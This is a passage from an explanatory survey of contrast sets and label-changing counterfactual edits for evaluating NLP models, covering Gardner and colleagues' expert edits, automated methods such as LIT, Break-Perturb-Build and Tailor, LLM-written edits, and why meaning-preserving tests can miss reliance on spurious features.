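Gardner and colleagues describe the problem geometrically. If every possible input were a point on a sheet of paper, coloured by its correct label, the border between the colours might be very crooked. But if a dataset's makers happen to collect no points from certain regions, a much simpler border will separate the points they did collect. Gardner and colleagues call these missing regions systematic gaps. SNLI's shortage of entailment examples containing "cat" is one, and because the test set has the same gap, a model that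 learns the simpler border can still score well.

No one can fill all the gaps in a language, because there are too many possible sentences. Gardner and colleagues propose filling in the immediate surroundings of some test examples instead. Let x be the pivot, x′ another input with the correct label y′, and d(x, x′) the distance between the two inputs. The local decision boundary around x is

{(x′, y′) : d(x, x′) < ε}

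where ε is some small distance. It is a slightly odd use of "boundary", since the set contains every labelled input near the pivot and not only those along the border. Gardner and colleagues chose it because sentences don't form a continuous space in which one could draw a line.

A contrast set C(x) is any sample from that neighbourhood. If ŷ(x′) is the model's answer to x′, the model is consistent on the set when

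ŷ(x′) = y′ for every (x′, y′) in C(x)

The definitions don't specify how to measure the distance between two sentences or how to choose the sample. Gardner and colleagues leave both decisions to experts, preferably the people who made the dataset. Those people know which abilities they meant to test, and the researchers doubted they could explain this well enough to crowd workers. An expert lists the phenomena that matter for the dataset, then picks examples from the test set and edits them to test each phenomenon. The edits should not introduce new kinds of difficulty.

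The experts write their edits without checking how a model answers them. This is the main difference from an adversarial search such as TextFooler's, which keeps editing until a particular model fails. A test built from one model's mistakes may mostly reflect that model's weaknesses, and it could be easy or hard for another model for reasons unrelated to the task. Gardner and colleagues do allow the experts to run a model on a handful of trial edits to choose which phenomena to pursue, as long as they then stop consulting it. They also prefer a dataset's makers to write the contrast sets before releasing the dataset, since later authors already know where existing models fail. Their own ten contrast sets, however, were all for datasets that had already been released.

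### Editing DROP

DROP is a reading-comprehension dataset whose questions require counting, sorting and arithmetic. Its Wikipedia passages describe American football games, census results and wars. The crowd workers who wrote the questions left patterns that a model could exploit. The most common answer to "How many...?" questions is 2, and questions about the order of events usually follow the order of the passage.

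Gardner and colleagues edited the questions in three ways. First, they added steps of reasoning, especially to questions about wars and censuses, which tended to need fewer steps than those about football. A football question might already require finding the difference in yards between a team's first and last touchdowns. Second, they reversed part of a question's meaning, by changing "shortest" to "longest" or "later" to "earlier", or by asking which countries took part instead of how many. Third, they rearranged events. For a question about which of two battles came first, they could swap the battles in the question, move them around in the passage, or exchange their dates.

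They then sorted 100 of the edited questions by type. The model, a version of BERT adapted for DROP, scored 67.5 out of 100 on questions with added reasoning steps, 53.2 on those with reversed meanings and 47.3 on those with rearranged events. It did best on the added steps, though these might seem the hardest for a model. It did worst where a pattern in the original data, the match between the order of the question and the order of the passage, would mislead it. Only about 25 questions had rearranged events, so the exact figure for that type is uncertain, but a single accuracy score would hide such differences between types.

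Some datasets need different edits. Each example in NLVR2 consists of two photographs and a sentence, and a model classifies the sentence as true or false of them. In one contrast set, the photographs show two similar chow dogs face to face. The editors changed "chow dogs" to "cats", "two" to "three" and "similarly-colored" to "differently-colored". Each change makes the sentence false. They also kept the sentence and replaced a photograph, which tests whether the model uses the photographs.

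### What the models of 2020 scored

For each dataset, Gardner and colleagues took a model that was at or near the state of the art, trained it only on the original training data, and tested it on the original test set and the edits. The table covers eight of the ten datasets, and all the figures are from 2020. The contrast score excludes the pivots, while consistency includes them.

| Dataset and task | Metric | Original | Contrast | Consistency |
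|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb: sentiment of film reviews | Accuracy | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| PERSPECTRUM: whether an argument supports a claim | Accuracy | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
| BoolQ: yes-or-no questions about a passage | Accuracy | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| NLVR2: whether a sentence fits two photographs | Accuracy | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
| QUOREF: working out who or what a passage refers to | F1 | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 |
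| ROPES: applying a cause and effect to a new situation | Exact match | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6 |
| DROP: numerical reading comprehension | F1 | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| UD English: attaching prepositional phrases | Attachment score | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |

F1 gives partial credit when the model's answer overlaps with the gold answer, while exact match requires the two to be identical. In the consistency scores for DROP, QUOREF and ROPES, an answer counts as correct if its F1 is above 0.8.

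Every model did worse on the edits, by anywhere from 4.6 points on PERSPECTRUM to 25.7 on DROP. The results are hard to compare because the models, metrics and edits all differ. Set size also matters, since a larger set gives a model more chances to fail, and BoolQ has almost five edited questions for each pivot while IMDb has one. Still, consistency on IMDb and PERSPECTRUM was high enough for Gardner and colleagues to conclude that models already handled those tasks reasonably well.

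The parser had the lowest consistency in the table. A dependency parser works out which words in a sentence depend on which others. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the phrase "with local US commanders" identifies who the talks would be with, so it depends on "talks". In "They demanded talks with great urgency", the phrase "with great urgency" describes how they made the demand, so it depends on "demanded". The sentences differ only after "with", so only those words determine what the phrase depends on.

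One researcher made 150 such pairs. In half of them the edit moved the phrase from the verb to the noun, and in the other half from the noun to the verb. The parser got both versions right in 17.3% of the pairs. Together with its scores on the originals and the edits, this means that it got exactly one version right in about 76%. A parser that chose between "demanded" and "talks" without using the rest of the phrase would produce much the same result. Gardner and colleagues think the parser did roughly this, because it had learned that "with" goes better with one of the two words and chose that word in both versions.

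*Competency Problems* gives some evidence for this explanation. Gardner and colleagues counted how often each verb-preposition pair in the training data occurred with each kind of attachment, and found that many of the pairs in the contrast set had a clear or nearly clear bias towards one kind. They say only that this could explain the low consistency, and such a bias isn't always an artifact. For example, an "of" phrase after "have" almost never attaches to the verb, and a good parser should use that pattern.

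The same type of parser scores 95.7% on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of parsed English sentences. That test contains relatively few such ambiguous phrases, so a parser can parse them badly and still score very well overall. Some of the difficulty was present before the edits. On the unedited sentences, the parser got the chosen phrases right only 64.7% of the time, compared with about 78% on the same measure for all words.

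### Are the edited examples simply harder?

If the editors had made the questions confusing or labelled some of them wrongly, model scores would fall for reasons unrelated to artifacts. Gardner and colleagues therefore took the tests themselves. For each of four datasets, they answered at least 100 original examples and one edited version of each, and no one answered examples they had written themselves. Their scores on the original and edited examples were 94.3 and 93.9 on IMDb, 91.5 and 90.3 on PERSPECTRUM, 76.0 and 73.0 on ROPES, and 95.2 and 88.4 on QUOREF.

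On IMDb and PERSPECTRUM, the edits made almost no difference to people's scores, so added difficulty can't account for the models' losses. On QUOREF, people lost 6.8 points and the model lost 15.1, so a good part of the model's loss may come from harder or noisier questions. There are no human scores for DROP or for parsing, which had the most striking results. The people who took the tests were researchers who knew what contrast sets were for, so they may have read more carefully than ordinary readers would.

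A contrast set can reveal that a model goes wrong near a pivot but can't confirm that it doesn't, so Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that their tests have "only negative predictive power". An editor writes one to five variants of each example, and the model might fail on any of the countless others. A consistency score is therefore an upper limit, because adding more variants to the same sets can lower it but never raise it. Gardner and colleagues point out that ordinary test sets and automatic perturbations have the same weakness.

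### Crowd workers or experts

The two methods share an editing principle but differ in most other respects. Kaushik and colleagues paid crowd workers to revise each review once and wanted the revisions used as training data. Gardner and colleagues had researchers write the edits, often several for the same example, and kept all of them out of training. A model trained on contrast sets from the same editors who wrote the test can learn their habits, and a high score may then reflect that.

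IMDb allows a rough comparison of expert and crowd edits, because Gardner and colleagues had experts re-edit the reviews that Kaushik's workers had revised. They also reused Kaushik's BERT setup and training data. Their model scored 93.8% on the originals and 84.2% on the experts' edits. The closest of Kaushik's models, trained on 19,000 originals, scored 93.2% on the originals and 88.3% on the crowd's revisions. The experts' edits seem somewhat harder for a model, and the human scores on IMDb suggest that this isn't because they are unclear. But the figures come from separate training runs, and a gap of four points on 488 reviews is too small to settle whether experts are worth the extra effort.

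Expert edits are not always tiny. One changes a viewer who was "extremely tolerant" and felt sick by the end into one who was "extremely amused" and felt happy. Another turns the greatest film of 2002 into the most horrendous one and also describes it as cheap-looking. The definition of a contrast set leaves the distance between the original and the edit undefined, so what counts as a small change to a long review is a matter of judgment.

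People also make mistakes. For a dataset called CEBaB, crowd workers edited reviews to change what they said about food or service, and five other workers labelled each version. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) tested automatic judges on 529 of these edits. The sample deliberately included all 89 edits in the chosen part of the data that, according to most of the five labellers, had failed to change the intended label. It left out some successful edits, so the true failure rate is lower than 89 in 529. Such failures show why Kaushik and colleagues needed a second round of checking for their sentence pairs.

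Changing the label every time also has a less obvious drawback. Of the 100 "horror" reviews discussed earlier, 70 are negative. If every edit reverses the label, the edited reviews are just as lopsided in the other direction. If only half of the edits do, 35 of the 70 negative reviews stay negative and 15 of the 30 positive ones become negative, which makes 50 of each.

Gardner and colleagues derive this rule more generally in *Competency Problems*. They picture a biased writer who, on coming up with an example that has a certain feature and a negative label, throws it away with probability r and tries again. With two equally common labels, the share of positive examples among those with the feature is then

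p(positive | feature) = 1 / (2 − r)

An unbiased writer has r = 0 and a share of one half. With r = 0.5, the share is two-thirds, and collecting more examples from the same writer doesn't lower it. Under strong assumptions that real edits admittedly don't satisfy, the edited examples are free of this bias if edits change the label half the time.

"Competency Problems" (Gardner et al., 2021) tests whether edits weaken the correlation between single words and labels, using two of the 2020 contrast sets. In BoolQ, the typical word appeared with a changed label about 43% of the time, and almost all the words in the edited questions had little correlation with the label. The IMDb edits always changed the label, and words in the edited reviews were about as correlated with the label as words in the originals. The paper recommends changing the label in roughly half of the edits.

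The skew cancels out when an original and its revision are scored together, but it affects the contrast scores, which cover only the edited examples. On IMDb, a model that relies on the word "horror" will do worse on those examples than on a balanced set of reviews, just as the hypothesis-only model scored below chance on the revised premises. A low contrast score is therefore a good sign that a model uses such features, but it overstates how often they would mislead the model in ordinary use.

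### The cost, and the doubt about automation

Most of the contrast sets took their editors one to three minutes per example, or 17 to 50 hours for a thousand. DROP took about 16 hours for 947 questions, while IMDb took around 70 hours for 588 reviews. Each pair of sentences for the parser took 10 to 15 minutes, because few sentences in the test data had the right kind of ambiguity, and the editor then had to think of a natural replacement phrase and annotate the grammar of the new sentence. For most datasets the total is still small compared with the work of creating the dataset, as Gardner and colleagues stress. But experts have to repeat the process for each dataset, because the list of phenomena that matter for DROP is of no use for parsing.

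They considered automating the edits and were happy to do so for the easier ones, such as rewording by back-translation or replacing words by rule. But they thought that, in most cases, only a program already able to do the task could make edits that change the answer. For example, one BoolQ question asks whether Deion Sanders, an American athlete, ever won a World Series, and the answer is no. The editor replaced "win" with "play in", which changes the answer to yes because the passage mentions that he took part in the 1992 series. To make that edit and label it correctly, the editor had to find the relevant sentence and understand what it implies, as a model must do to answer the question.

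In their 2020 follow-up, Kaushik and colleagues tried four programs then available for rewriting positive reviews as negative ones and vice versa. They trained four kinds of classifier on each program's output and compared them with classifiers trained on the crowd workers' revisions by testing both on Amazon reviews, Yelp reviews and tweets. The classifier trained on human revisions did better in all 48 comparisons.

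## The case for automating edits that change the label

A program that edits a test example has the original gold label and a record of what it changed, which the model being tested does not. These are sometimes enough to label the edited example correctly, even if the program can't do the task itself, though Gardner and colleagues doubted this was possible. For example, if the gold answer is that a team scored two touchdowns in the first quarter, a program can change the question to whether the team scored more than three in that quarter and label it "no" without reading the passage.

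It is hard to find edits that let a program work out the new label but don't make the test trivial. Researchers have tried grammatical rules, invented passages and arithmetic on the original answer. Others have had a person assign the label or relied on a language model to get it right.

### Labelling by grammatical rule

In natural language inference, some grammatical changes have a fairly predictable effect on the label. For example, the dataset labels the premise "Alice is driving a car" and the hypothesis "Alice is playing piano" a contradiction. If the premise becomes "Alice may be driving a car", it no longer states what Alice is doing, so the label becomes neutral. Adding "may" to the premise of an entailment also makes the label neutral. A program can apply this rule because it doesn't depend on what the sentences are about.

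*Linguistically-Informed Transformations (LIT)* (Li, Shengshuo and colleagues, 2020) describes a system built around such rules. LIT parses a sentence with the English Resource Grammar, a hand-written description of English that took more than twenty years to build. The parse includes a formal representation of the sentence's meaning, with features such as tense. A rule changes this representation, and the grammar generates sentences that express the new meaning. GPT-2, an early language model, then ranks these sentences so that LIT can keep the most natural one.

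LIT also changes labels by giving the two sentences different tenses. Alice could be about to drive a car and have played the piano earlier, so that pair is neutral too. Other rules, which keep the label, turn both sentences into the passive ("A car is being driven by Alice") or into it-clefts ("It is Alice who is driving a car"). Because one system makes both kinds of edit, the scores are easier to compare than those from separate studies. The table gives the percentage accuracy on MultiNLI of RoBERTa-large, a more thoroughly trained relative of BERT.

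| Edit | New label | Original pairs | Edited pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sentences passive | Unchanged | 95.3 | 91.0 |
| Both sentences it-clefts | Unchanged | 91.9 | 85.2 |
| Past premise, future hypothesis | Neutral | 91.6 | 42.0 |
| "May" added to the premise | Neutral | 90.9 | 15.1 |
| Future premise, past hypothesis | Neutral | 93.2 | 5.4 |

RoBERTa seems fairly robust on passives and it-clefts alone. It did much worse on the label-changing edits, but their labels are also less reliable. Three experts checked 100 edited pairs and agreed with 92% of the labels that LIT had kept and 76% of those it had changed. For example, the tense rule gives the wrong label if Alice died, because she won't be eating later. Still, someone who always agreed with the experts would score about 76% on the label-changing edits, so faulty labels can't explain scores of 15% and 5%.

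The model had little chance to learn these distinctions from MultiNLI. Li and colleagues found "may" in only 0.58% of sentences in the part of the dataset that LIT could transform, and they suggest that such gaps could explain the low scores.

Every label-changing edit in these experiments makes the answer neutral, so a model could do well by answering "neutral" whenever "may" appears. LIT also transformed only about a fifth of the sentence pairs in each dataset. The grammar is more likely to fail on complicated sentences, so the test probably leaves out many of the harder ones.

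### Inventing the passage

Reading comprehension passages are harder to edit by rule because the answer may depend on several sentences. In *Semantics Altering Modifications for Evaluating Comprehension in Machine Reading*, Schlegel, Nenadic and Batista-Navarro (2020) thought that automatically editing existing passages wasn't feasible because a program couldn't trace how each change affected the answer, so they had a program write new passages instead.

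The program starts with a list of events in an imaginary football match, with the player, time and distance for each. It then uses templates to turn each event into a sentence. In one report, Naomi Daniel curls in a goal from 26 metres and Amanda Collins scores from 23. The answer to "Who scored the farthest goal?" is Daniel. If the program instead writes that Daniel "almost curled in" a goal, the answer becomes Collins. In other versions, Daniel "couldn't curl in" the goal or "lacked the nerve" to do so. The program gets the new answer from its list of events, without having to interpret the passage.

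A model trained on Wikipedia might do badly on football reports for reasons unrelated to "almost". Schlegel and colleagues therefore made a third version of each passage, without the sentence about Daniel. Their measure uses only the questions that a model answers correctly in both the original version and this shortened one:

DICE = (questions answered correctly in all three versions) / (questions answered correctly in the original and shortened versions)

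A model included in this calculation has correctly identified Daniel when she scored and Collins when the report doesn't mention Daniel's goal. If it then fails on the edited version, unfamiliarity with football reports is unlikely to be the reason.

The researchers tested twelve models, each trained on four datasets in turn. The average score was 19% and the best was 40%. People correctly answered 87% of a sample of 100 edited questions. When the models failed, they gave the original answer in 82% of cases, which shows under-sensitivity to the edits. They did worst on adverbs such as "almost", with an average of 14%, and best on explicit negation, with 26%.

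These adverbs appear in 5% to 22% of the passages in each training set, so they weren't new to the models. But when the researchers examined 647 questions whose answers were near one of these adverbs, they found only one where the adverb changed the answer. A model could ignore "almost" throughout its training and get hardly any questions wrong as a result. This is a good example of what Gardner and colleagues call a systematic gap.

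However, passages written by a program can have artifacts too. Schlegel and colleagues trained a BERT model on their generated data with the words of the question hidden, and it still answered 28% of the edited examples correctly, twice the score from guessing among answers of the right type. The models in the main comparison hadn't trained on this data, so they couldn't have learned its artifacts.

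### Changing one step of a question

*Break, Perturb, Build* (Geva, Wolfson and Berant, 2021) keeps the passages from existing datasets and changes the reasoning that the questions require. One original question is "How many more native Hindi speakers are there compared to native Kannada speakers?" A trained model breaks it into steps: find the two groups, count each and take the difference. A rule changes "difference" to "sum", and a second model turns the steps back into a question about the combined total.

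To find the new answer, the program looks in the passage for two numbers whose difference is the original answer, and adds them. For example, if the passage mentions 500 Hindi speakers and 300 Kannada speakers, and the original answer is 200, the new answer is 800. The program discards the question if more than one pair fits. It also discards the question if the original answer is below ten, because small answers may come from counting things in the passage.

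An automatic method that can't find the numbers in a question can still constrain the answer. The sum of two non-negative numbers can't be smaller than their difference, so if the difference is more than 150, a model that answers "150" for the sum must be wrong, even though nobody has worked out the right answer.

Other rules are even simpler. The program can change "Which group is smaller, people or households?" to ask which is larger, and the new answer is the group that wasn't the answer before. When the program removes a step from a question, there is often no simple rule for finding the new answer, so a reading-comprehension model answers the remaining steps one at a time. The objection from Gardner and colleagues does apply here, because the model is doing the task, though in easier pieces. The model supplied 6% of the new answers for DROP and 62% of those for HotpotQA, a dataset whose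 questions combine information from more than one passage.

The program made 61,231 new examples from DROP, far more than anyone would write by hand. About 92% of them are only questions about how the original answer compares with some other number, so the test is less varied than the total suggests. The wording can also be clumsy. One example begins "If Kadeem Jack is a player in a league" and never becomes a grammatical question.

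Geva and colleagues left these yes-or-no questions out of their test of TASE, a model designed for questions like DROP's, because DROP has none and TASE couldn't have learned to answer them. On the other edits, its F1 fell from 83.5 to 54.8. About two-thirds of those edits removed a step from the question. This usually makes a question shorter and simpler, but TASE's score on these edits fell by almost 50 points. It evidently struggled with parts of questions that it could answer whole. The parts should be easier for a model that reasons through every step, so the result suggests that TASE got some of its answers another way.

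To measure how much of the fall came from faulty questions, Geva and colleagues had crowd workers check a sample. Three workers judged each question, and a majority accepted 85% of the edits for DROP, 89% for HotpotQA and 90% for the IIRC dataset. The researchers then compared scores on the accepted questions with scores on an unchecked sample that had the same mix of edit types. The table gives F1 scores. READER is a model based on BERT.

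| Model and dataset | Original questions | All edits | Unchecked sample, same mix | Accepted edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TASE, DROP | 83.5 | 54.8 | 57.3 | 65.9 |
| READER, HotpotQA | 82.2 | 49.9 | 54.5 | 58.1 |
| TASE, IIRC | 69.9 | 33.7 | 41.2 | 45.0 |

On DROP, TASE scored 26.2 points lower on the unchecked sample than on the original questions, but only 17.6 points lower on the accepted edits. Bad questions therefore accounted for about a third of the apparent loss on DROP, and about an eighth on the other two datasets. Geva and colleagues conclude that unchecked sets are good enough for evaluating robustness, because the loss remains large after checking.

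Unchecked questions seem adequate for the overall result but not for finer comparisons. One kind of edit changes the type of the last reasoning step, such as from "which came first" to "how many years apart". Only 55% of these edits were valid in the DROP sample. Performance was worse on the unchecked questions than on the originals, but better on the questions that passed the check. A researcher who skipped the check would have reported a weakness that doesn't appear on the valid questions.

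Checking a question took a median of 31 seconds, which Geva and colleagues describe as roughly ten times faster than writing contrast sets by hand. For DROP the time saved is much smaller, because the human editors needed only about a minute per question. If 31 seconds covers only one of the three checkers, checking an automatic edit took more labour than writing one by hand. But the checkers were crowd workers, whose time costs less than researchers' time.

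### Automating the writing but not the label

In *Tailor*, Ross, Wu and colleagues (2021) had people supply the new answers instead of computing them. The Tailor system marks each part of a sentence with a control code for its role, such as AGENT for whoever acts and PATIENT for whoever or whatever is acted on. A researcher writes a strategy for changing the codes, and a language model trained to follow them generates the new sentence.

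One BoolQ question asks whether Deadpool has a child in the comics. The passage mentions his daughter, so the answer is yes. Tailor can replace the AGENT, Deadpool, with "his bride", a phrase from the same passage, so that the question becomes whether his bride has a child. A person reads the passage and labels the new question "no".

Tailor can also produce sentence pairs like the ones Gardner and colleagues made for the parser. In "It has a diverse range of food at all prices and styles", the final phrase describes the food. Tailor removes this phrase and prompts the language model for a place expression that begins with "at". The result is "It has a diverse range of food at every turn", where the new phrase depends on "has". Such pairs took human editors far longer than most other edits, so automating them could save the most time.

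Two of the researchers judged Tailor's edits for 100 original examples per task. They found a usable edit for 82% of the BoolQ questions and 65% of the parsing sentences, but for each parsing sentence they could choose from ten candidates. They also accepted edits that needed minor corrections. These figures therefore measure how much Tailor helps a human editor, and they are weak evidence of how well it would work if nobody read its output.

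Ross and colleagues also compared Tailor's edits with the human edits by Gardner and colleagues. A model that scored 83% on BoolQ's original test scored 65% on both edited sets. The match is encouraging, but the two sets could be equally hard for different reasons. As Ross and colleagues point out, anyone can produce a low score by choosing edits that target a known weakness.

In the parsing examples, Tailor repeated words somewhat more often than the human editor when moving a phrase from the noun to the verb. Distinct words made up 78% of its new words, compared with 99% of the editor's. In the opposite direction, neither repeated a word. Less than 15% of the distinct words in Tailor's edits overlapped with the human ones, and Ross and colleagues suggest that Tailor could help fill in what people leave out. It may, but low overlap is weak evidence for this, because the pairs of crowd workers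 who revised the same reviews for Kaushik and colleagues also usually changed different words.

### Asking a language model for the edit

Recent language models don't need the codes and grammars, because they can follow instructions in plain English. *Zero-shot LLM-guided Counterfactual Generation* (Bhattacharjee, Moraffah and colleagues, 2024) describes a method called FIZLE. In one version, a model first lists the words that determine the label, then changes as few of them as it can to produce a different label. Given the horror-film review, it might list "beautiful" and "best" and replace them with "tedious" and "worst".

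*Enhancing NLP Robustness and Generalization through LLM-Generated Contrast Sets* (Lin, 2025) used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to rewrite SNLI hypotheses to fit new labels. In one premise, three children hold a boy down while another boy shoots at him with a water gun. The hypothesis "There are fewer than four children present" contradicts the premise, which describes five children. Gemini wrote 3,000 hypotheses in 90 minutes, while a person taking three minutes for each would have written 30 in the same time.

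ELECTRA-small scored 89.0% on the original test and 83.2% on Gemini's edits, a loss of about six points. BERT lost 16 points when crowd workers revised SNLI hypotheses for Kaushik and colleagues. The comparison is rough because the models and examples differ, but Gemini's edits may have been easier. The prompt for turning an entailment into a contradiction required the result to be "obvious", which makes a wrong label less likely but also moves the example further from the boundary that a contrast set is meant to test. Model-written hypotheses can also contain artifacts that help a model guess the label, as the earlier experiment with GPT-4's hypotheses showed.

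Lin read a random tenth of the edits and judged them accurate, but reported no error rate, and no second person checked them.

Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Truth or Twist?*, tested this kind of assumption with 90 native English speakers. Five models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families edited examples by two methods, one of which was FIZLE. People then chose a label for each edited text without help from a model. The researchers counted how often this label differed from the original one:

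- on SST-2, a set of short film reviews, in 42–73% of cases, depending on the model and method
- on AG News, where the task is to sort news articles by topic, in 62–87%
- on SNLI, in 100%

The result on film reviews is surprising, because reversing an opinion looks like the easiest of these tasks. Wang and colleagues suggest that some edits change too little to support the new label and leave the text ambiguous. Llama 3 70B did worse than the 8B version on SST-2 and AG News with both methods, although each figure is based on only 45 examples. The perfect score on SNLI is less impressive than it looks, because SNLI has three labels and an edit meant to produce a contradiction still counts as a change if it produces a neutral pair. These were mid-sized models from 2024, and a current one might well do better.

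Wang and colleagues tried using 15 other models to judge the labels, and even the best differed from the human results by an average of about 23 points. On SST-2, the judges usually found more changed labels than people did, and on SNLI they found fewer. Judges trained on the dataset were the best at classifying its original examples but were often poor at judging edits. This may be because they had learned the dataset's shortcuts, and an edit leaves many of the misleading words in place. Wang and colleagues conclude that the process still needs human oversight.

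Some published success rates don't measure whether edits change the gold label. Bhattacharjee and colleagues report that GPT-4o's edits to IMDb reviews changed a classifier's prediction in 99.6% of cases. This measure suits their purpose, which was to explain the classifier's decisions. But a classifier that relies on spurious features may change its prediction when the gold label stays the same.

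Bhattacharjee and colleagues couldn't easily verify changed labels without human annotators, so they asked language models to make each example harder while keeping its label. Their paper calls the results contrast sets, but they are a test of meaning-preserving edits. They tested a small classifier, DistilBERT, on edits from several models. The edits by GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini were easier than the originals in three of six comparisons. On IMDb, accuracy rose from 93.4% to 95.4% with GPT-4o's versions. On SNLI, both models made the test harder, though nobody checked whether the labels still held. By contrast, the experts' label-changing edits of IMDb reviews cut accuracy from 96.3% to 84.8%.

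### How model edits differ from human ones

The same study allows a rough comparison of edit size on IMDb, measured as the number of single-character changes between two versions divided by the length of the longer one. The experts' edits averaged 0.14. GPT-4's label-changing edits also averaged 0.14 with the two-step method, but those by the newer GPT-4o averaged 0.39 with that method and 0.56 with a single instruction. All the prompts asked for minimal changes. A model can therefore make edits as small on average as an expert's, but a newer model won't necessarily do so.

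It is hard to tell how small an edit to a review could have been, but the smallest change to numerical data can be calculated exactly. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025), language models had to change a record of a few numbers, such as details about a house, just enough to change their own prediction. OpenAI's o3 always changed the prediction, but it went further than necessary by an average of 16–50% of the range of the data, depending on the dataset. Across all the models, only about 3% of the edits were the smallest possible. A more explicit request for minimal edits helped, though most were still too large. If models edit text in the same way, their contrast sets will contain too many easy examples. These experiments are only indirect evidence of that, because they concern tables and each model's own predictions.

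Models can closely match what people write when a text is short and simple. *LIBERTy* (2026) gives this as the reason explanations based on model-written edits do well on CEBaB, the dataset of reviews that crowd workers edited. Both the workers and the models change as few words as they can to alter one feature of a review.

*LIBERTy* treats this similarity as a problem. It makes its reference texts by changing one factor in a known text-generating process and letting the change affect everything that depends on that factor. Model-written edits did poorly by this standard because they followed rough assumptions about what would change. The same criticism applies to human edits. A diner who had disliked the food might have written a completely different review, which a minimal edit wouldn't reproduce. But this matters more for explaining a model's behaviour than for testing it, because a contrast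 set needs close variants with correct labels, whether or not anyone would have written them.

Human and automatic edits can also reveal different weaknesses. When Geva and colleagues added automatic edits to TASE's training data, its score on automatic DROP edits rose from 54.8 to 66.5, but its score on the DROP edits that Gardner and colleagues wrote by hand rose only from 60.4 to 61.1. Testing a model on one kind of edit is therefore a poor substitute for testing it on the other.

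### What people still add

People no longer need to write most label-changing edits. They do still need to check the labels, and the importance of this depends on how researchers score the test. Suppose a contrast set has n edits and each has a correct label with probability v. If the errors are independent, the share of sets with no wrong label is

vⁿ

The IIRC edits averaged about five per question, and about 90% were valid. Since 0.9⁵ is 0.59, a model that answered every question correctly would have a contrast consistency of only about 59%. Checking a sample is enough to estimate the share of valid edits, but it leaves the faulty questions in the test. A consistency score means little unless someone checks every edit or the program makes only edits that almost never fail, such as comparing a known number with another.

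Edits are harder to check when the task is harder. A person can confirm in seconds that an edit has turned a review negative, but experts may disagree about whether a changed sentence makes a paper unsound. *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025) used GPT-4o-mini to introduce flaws into research papers to test whether automatic reviewers would notice. Splitting the edit into stages, each with its own request to the model, substantially improved the results. Human annotators then assessed 92 edits, and their agreement on whether an edit was correct was only 0.20, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

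People also choose what to test. Researchers wrote the rules in LIT and *Break, Perturb, Build* to test things they had decided a model should understand, such as tense or the order of two numbers. Lin prompted Gemini only to change the label and let it choose the edit. Lin lists the lack of linguistic categories as a limitation because it makes the errors harder to analyse.

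## Why a model can pass meaning-preserving tests and still rely on a spurious feature

Label-changing edits take extra work because a person or program must supply the new answer, but they can reveal faults that meaning-preserving edits often miss. A meaning-preserving test checks that a model's answer stays the same. The answer will stay the same whenever the edit leaves the feature the model relies on unchanged, even if that feature has nothing to do with the correct answer.

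### A classifier that reads only the genre

A dataset might contain 500 reviews of horror films, 450 of them negative, and 500 reviews of westerns, 450 of them positive. A classifier that uses only the genre, and outputs "negative" for horror films and "positive" for westerns, would get 900 of the 1,000 reviews right, an accuracy of 90%.

Suppose a program edits every review without changing its meaning. It replaces "beautiful" with "gorgeous", swaps letters and rewords whole sentences. Because the genre stays clear, no prediction changes, so accuracy stays at 90% and the attack success rate is 0%. In *Brittlebench*, GPT-5 lost 5.7 points under the most harmful kind of paraphrase, so by this standard the genre classifier is more robust than GPT-5.

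Next, an editor reverses the sentiment of every review and keeps the genre. The predictions again stay the same, but every gold label has changed. The 900 correct answers become wrong and the 100 wrong ones become right, so accuracy on the edited reviews is 10%. The classifier gets exactly one version of each review right, so its contrast consistency is 0%.

The same arithmetic holds for any task with two labels. If the edits reverse every label and a model's predictions stay the same, then

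accuracy after editing = 1 − accuracy before editing

A more reliable shortcut therefore produces a lower score. The hypothesis-only model that fell from 69% to 15.4% on revised premises is a real example, though its task has three labels instead of two.

Most models are less extreme. Suppose another classifier correctly identifies the opinion in 700 of the reviews and uses the genre in the other 300, where the genre is right 90% of the time. It gets 700 + 270 reviews right, an accuracy of 97%. If it can still identify the opinion in the same 700 reviews after an editor reverses the opinions, it gets 700 + 30 right, or 73%, and its contrast consistency is 70%. If a program only reworded the reviews, the classifier's accuracy would stay at 97% and none of its predictions would change.

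*Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes an invariance test as one in which an analyst changes a property that should not causally affect the label. So the analyst has to think of the property before testing it.

### Which features the edits touch

A program could easily expose the genre classifier by swapping "horror" and "western" throughout the reviews. The sentiment of every review would stay the same, but every prediction would change, so accuracy would fall from 90% to 10%, as it did when the editor reversed the sentiment. The swap still counts as a meaning-preserving edit, and CheckList's invariance tests allow it. A synonym search such as TextFooler's would be unlikely to try it, because "western" isn't a synonym of "horror".

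Some automatic edits that keep the answer are very effective at exposing a model's reliance on shortcuts. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) used a program to add a distracting sentence to each passage without changing the correct answer. The average F1 of sixteen published models fell from 75% to 36%. A model that looks for the sentence sharing the most words with the question is vulnerable to a distractor that shares those words. In later experiments in *DuReader_robust*, models did worse on misleading passages when the misleading part shared more words with the question.

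A model can also pass a contrast set and fail an automatic test. For example, a classifier might label sentiment perfectly when every word is spelt correctly but guess when a word is misspelt. Human editors usually spell correctly, so this classifier would get every member of every contrast set right. The table gives the three imaginary classifiers' scores in per cent, assuming that each review in the typo test contains a misspelling.

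| Classifier | Original | Typos added | Genre swapped | Sentiment reversed | Contrast consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads only the genre | 90 | 90 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Reads sentiment, falls back on genre | 97 | 97 | 73 | 73 | 70 |
| Reads sentiment, guesses after a misspelling | 100 | 50 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Both tests are useful. Someone making label-changing edits doesn't have to suspect that the model relies on genre, just as Kaushik's crowd workers didn't have to know which words were a problem. But the result doesn't identify the shortcut. A score of 10% after reversing the sentiment could reflect reliance on the genre, the director's name or the length of the review, while a genre swap tests one explanation directly.

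Label-changing edits can miss shortcuts too. A classifier that only counts favourable and unfavourable words will pass if editors always replace "best" with "worst", but it will fail on the review from Kaushik's study in which the editor wrote that the world of Atlantis was "supposed to be fantastic", because "fantastic" still counts as favourable.

### Counterfactual invariance

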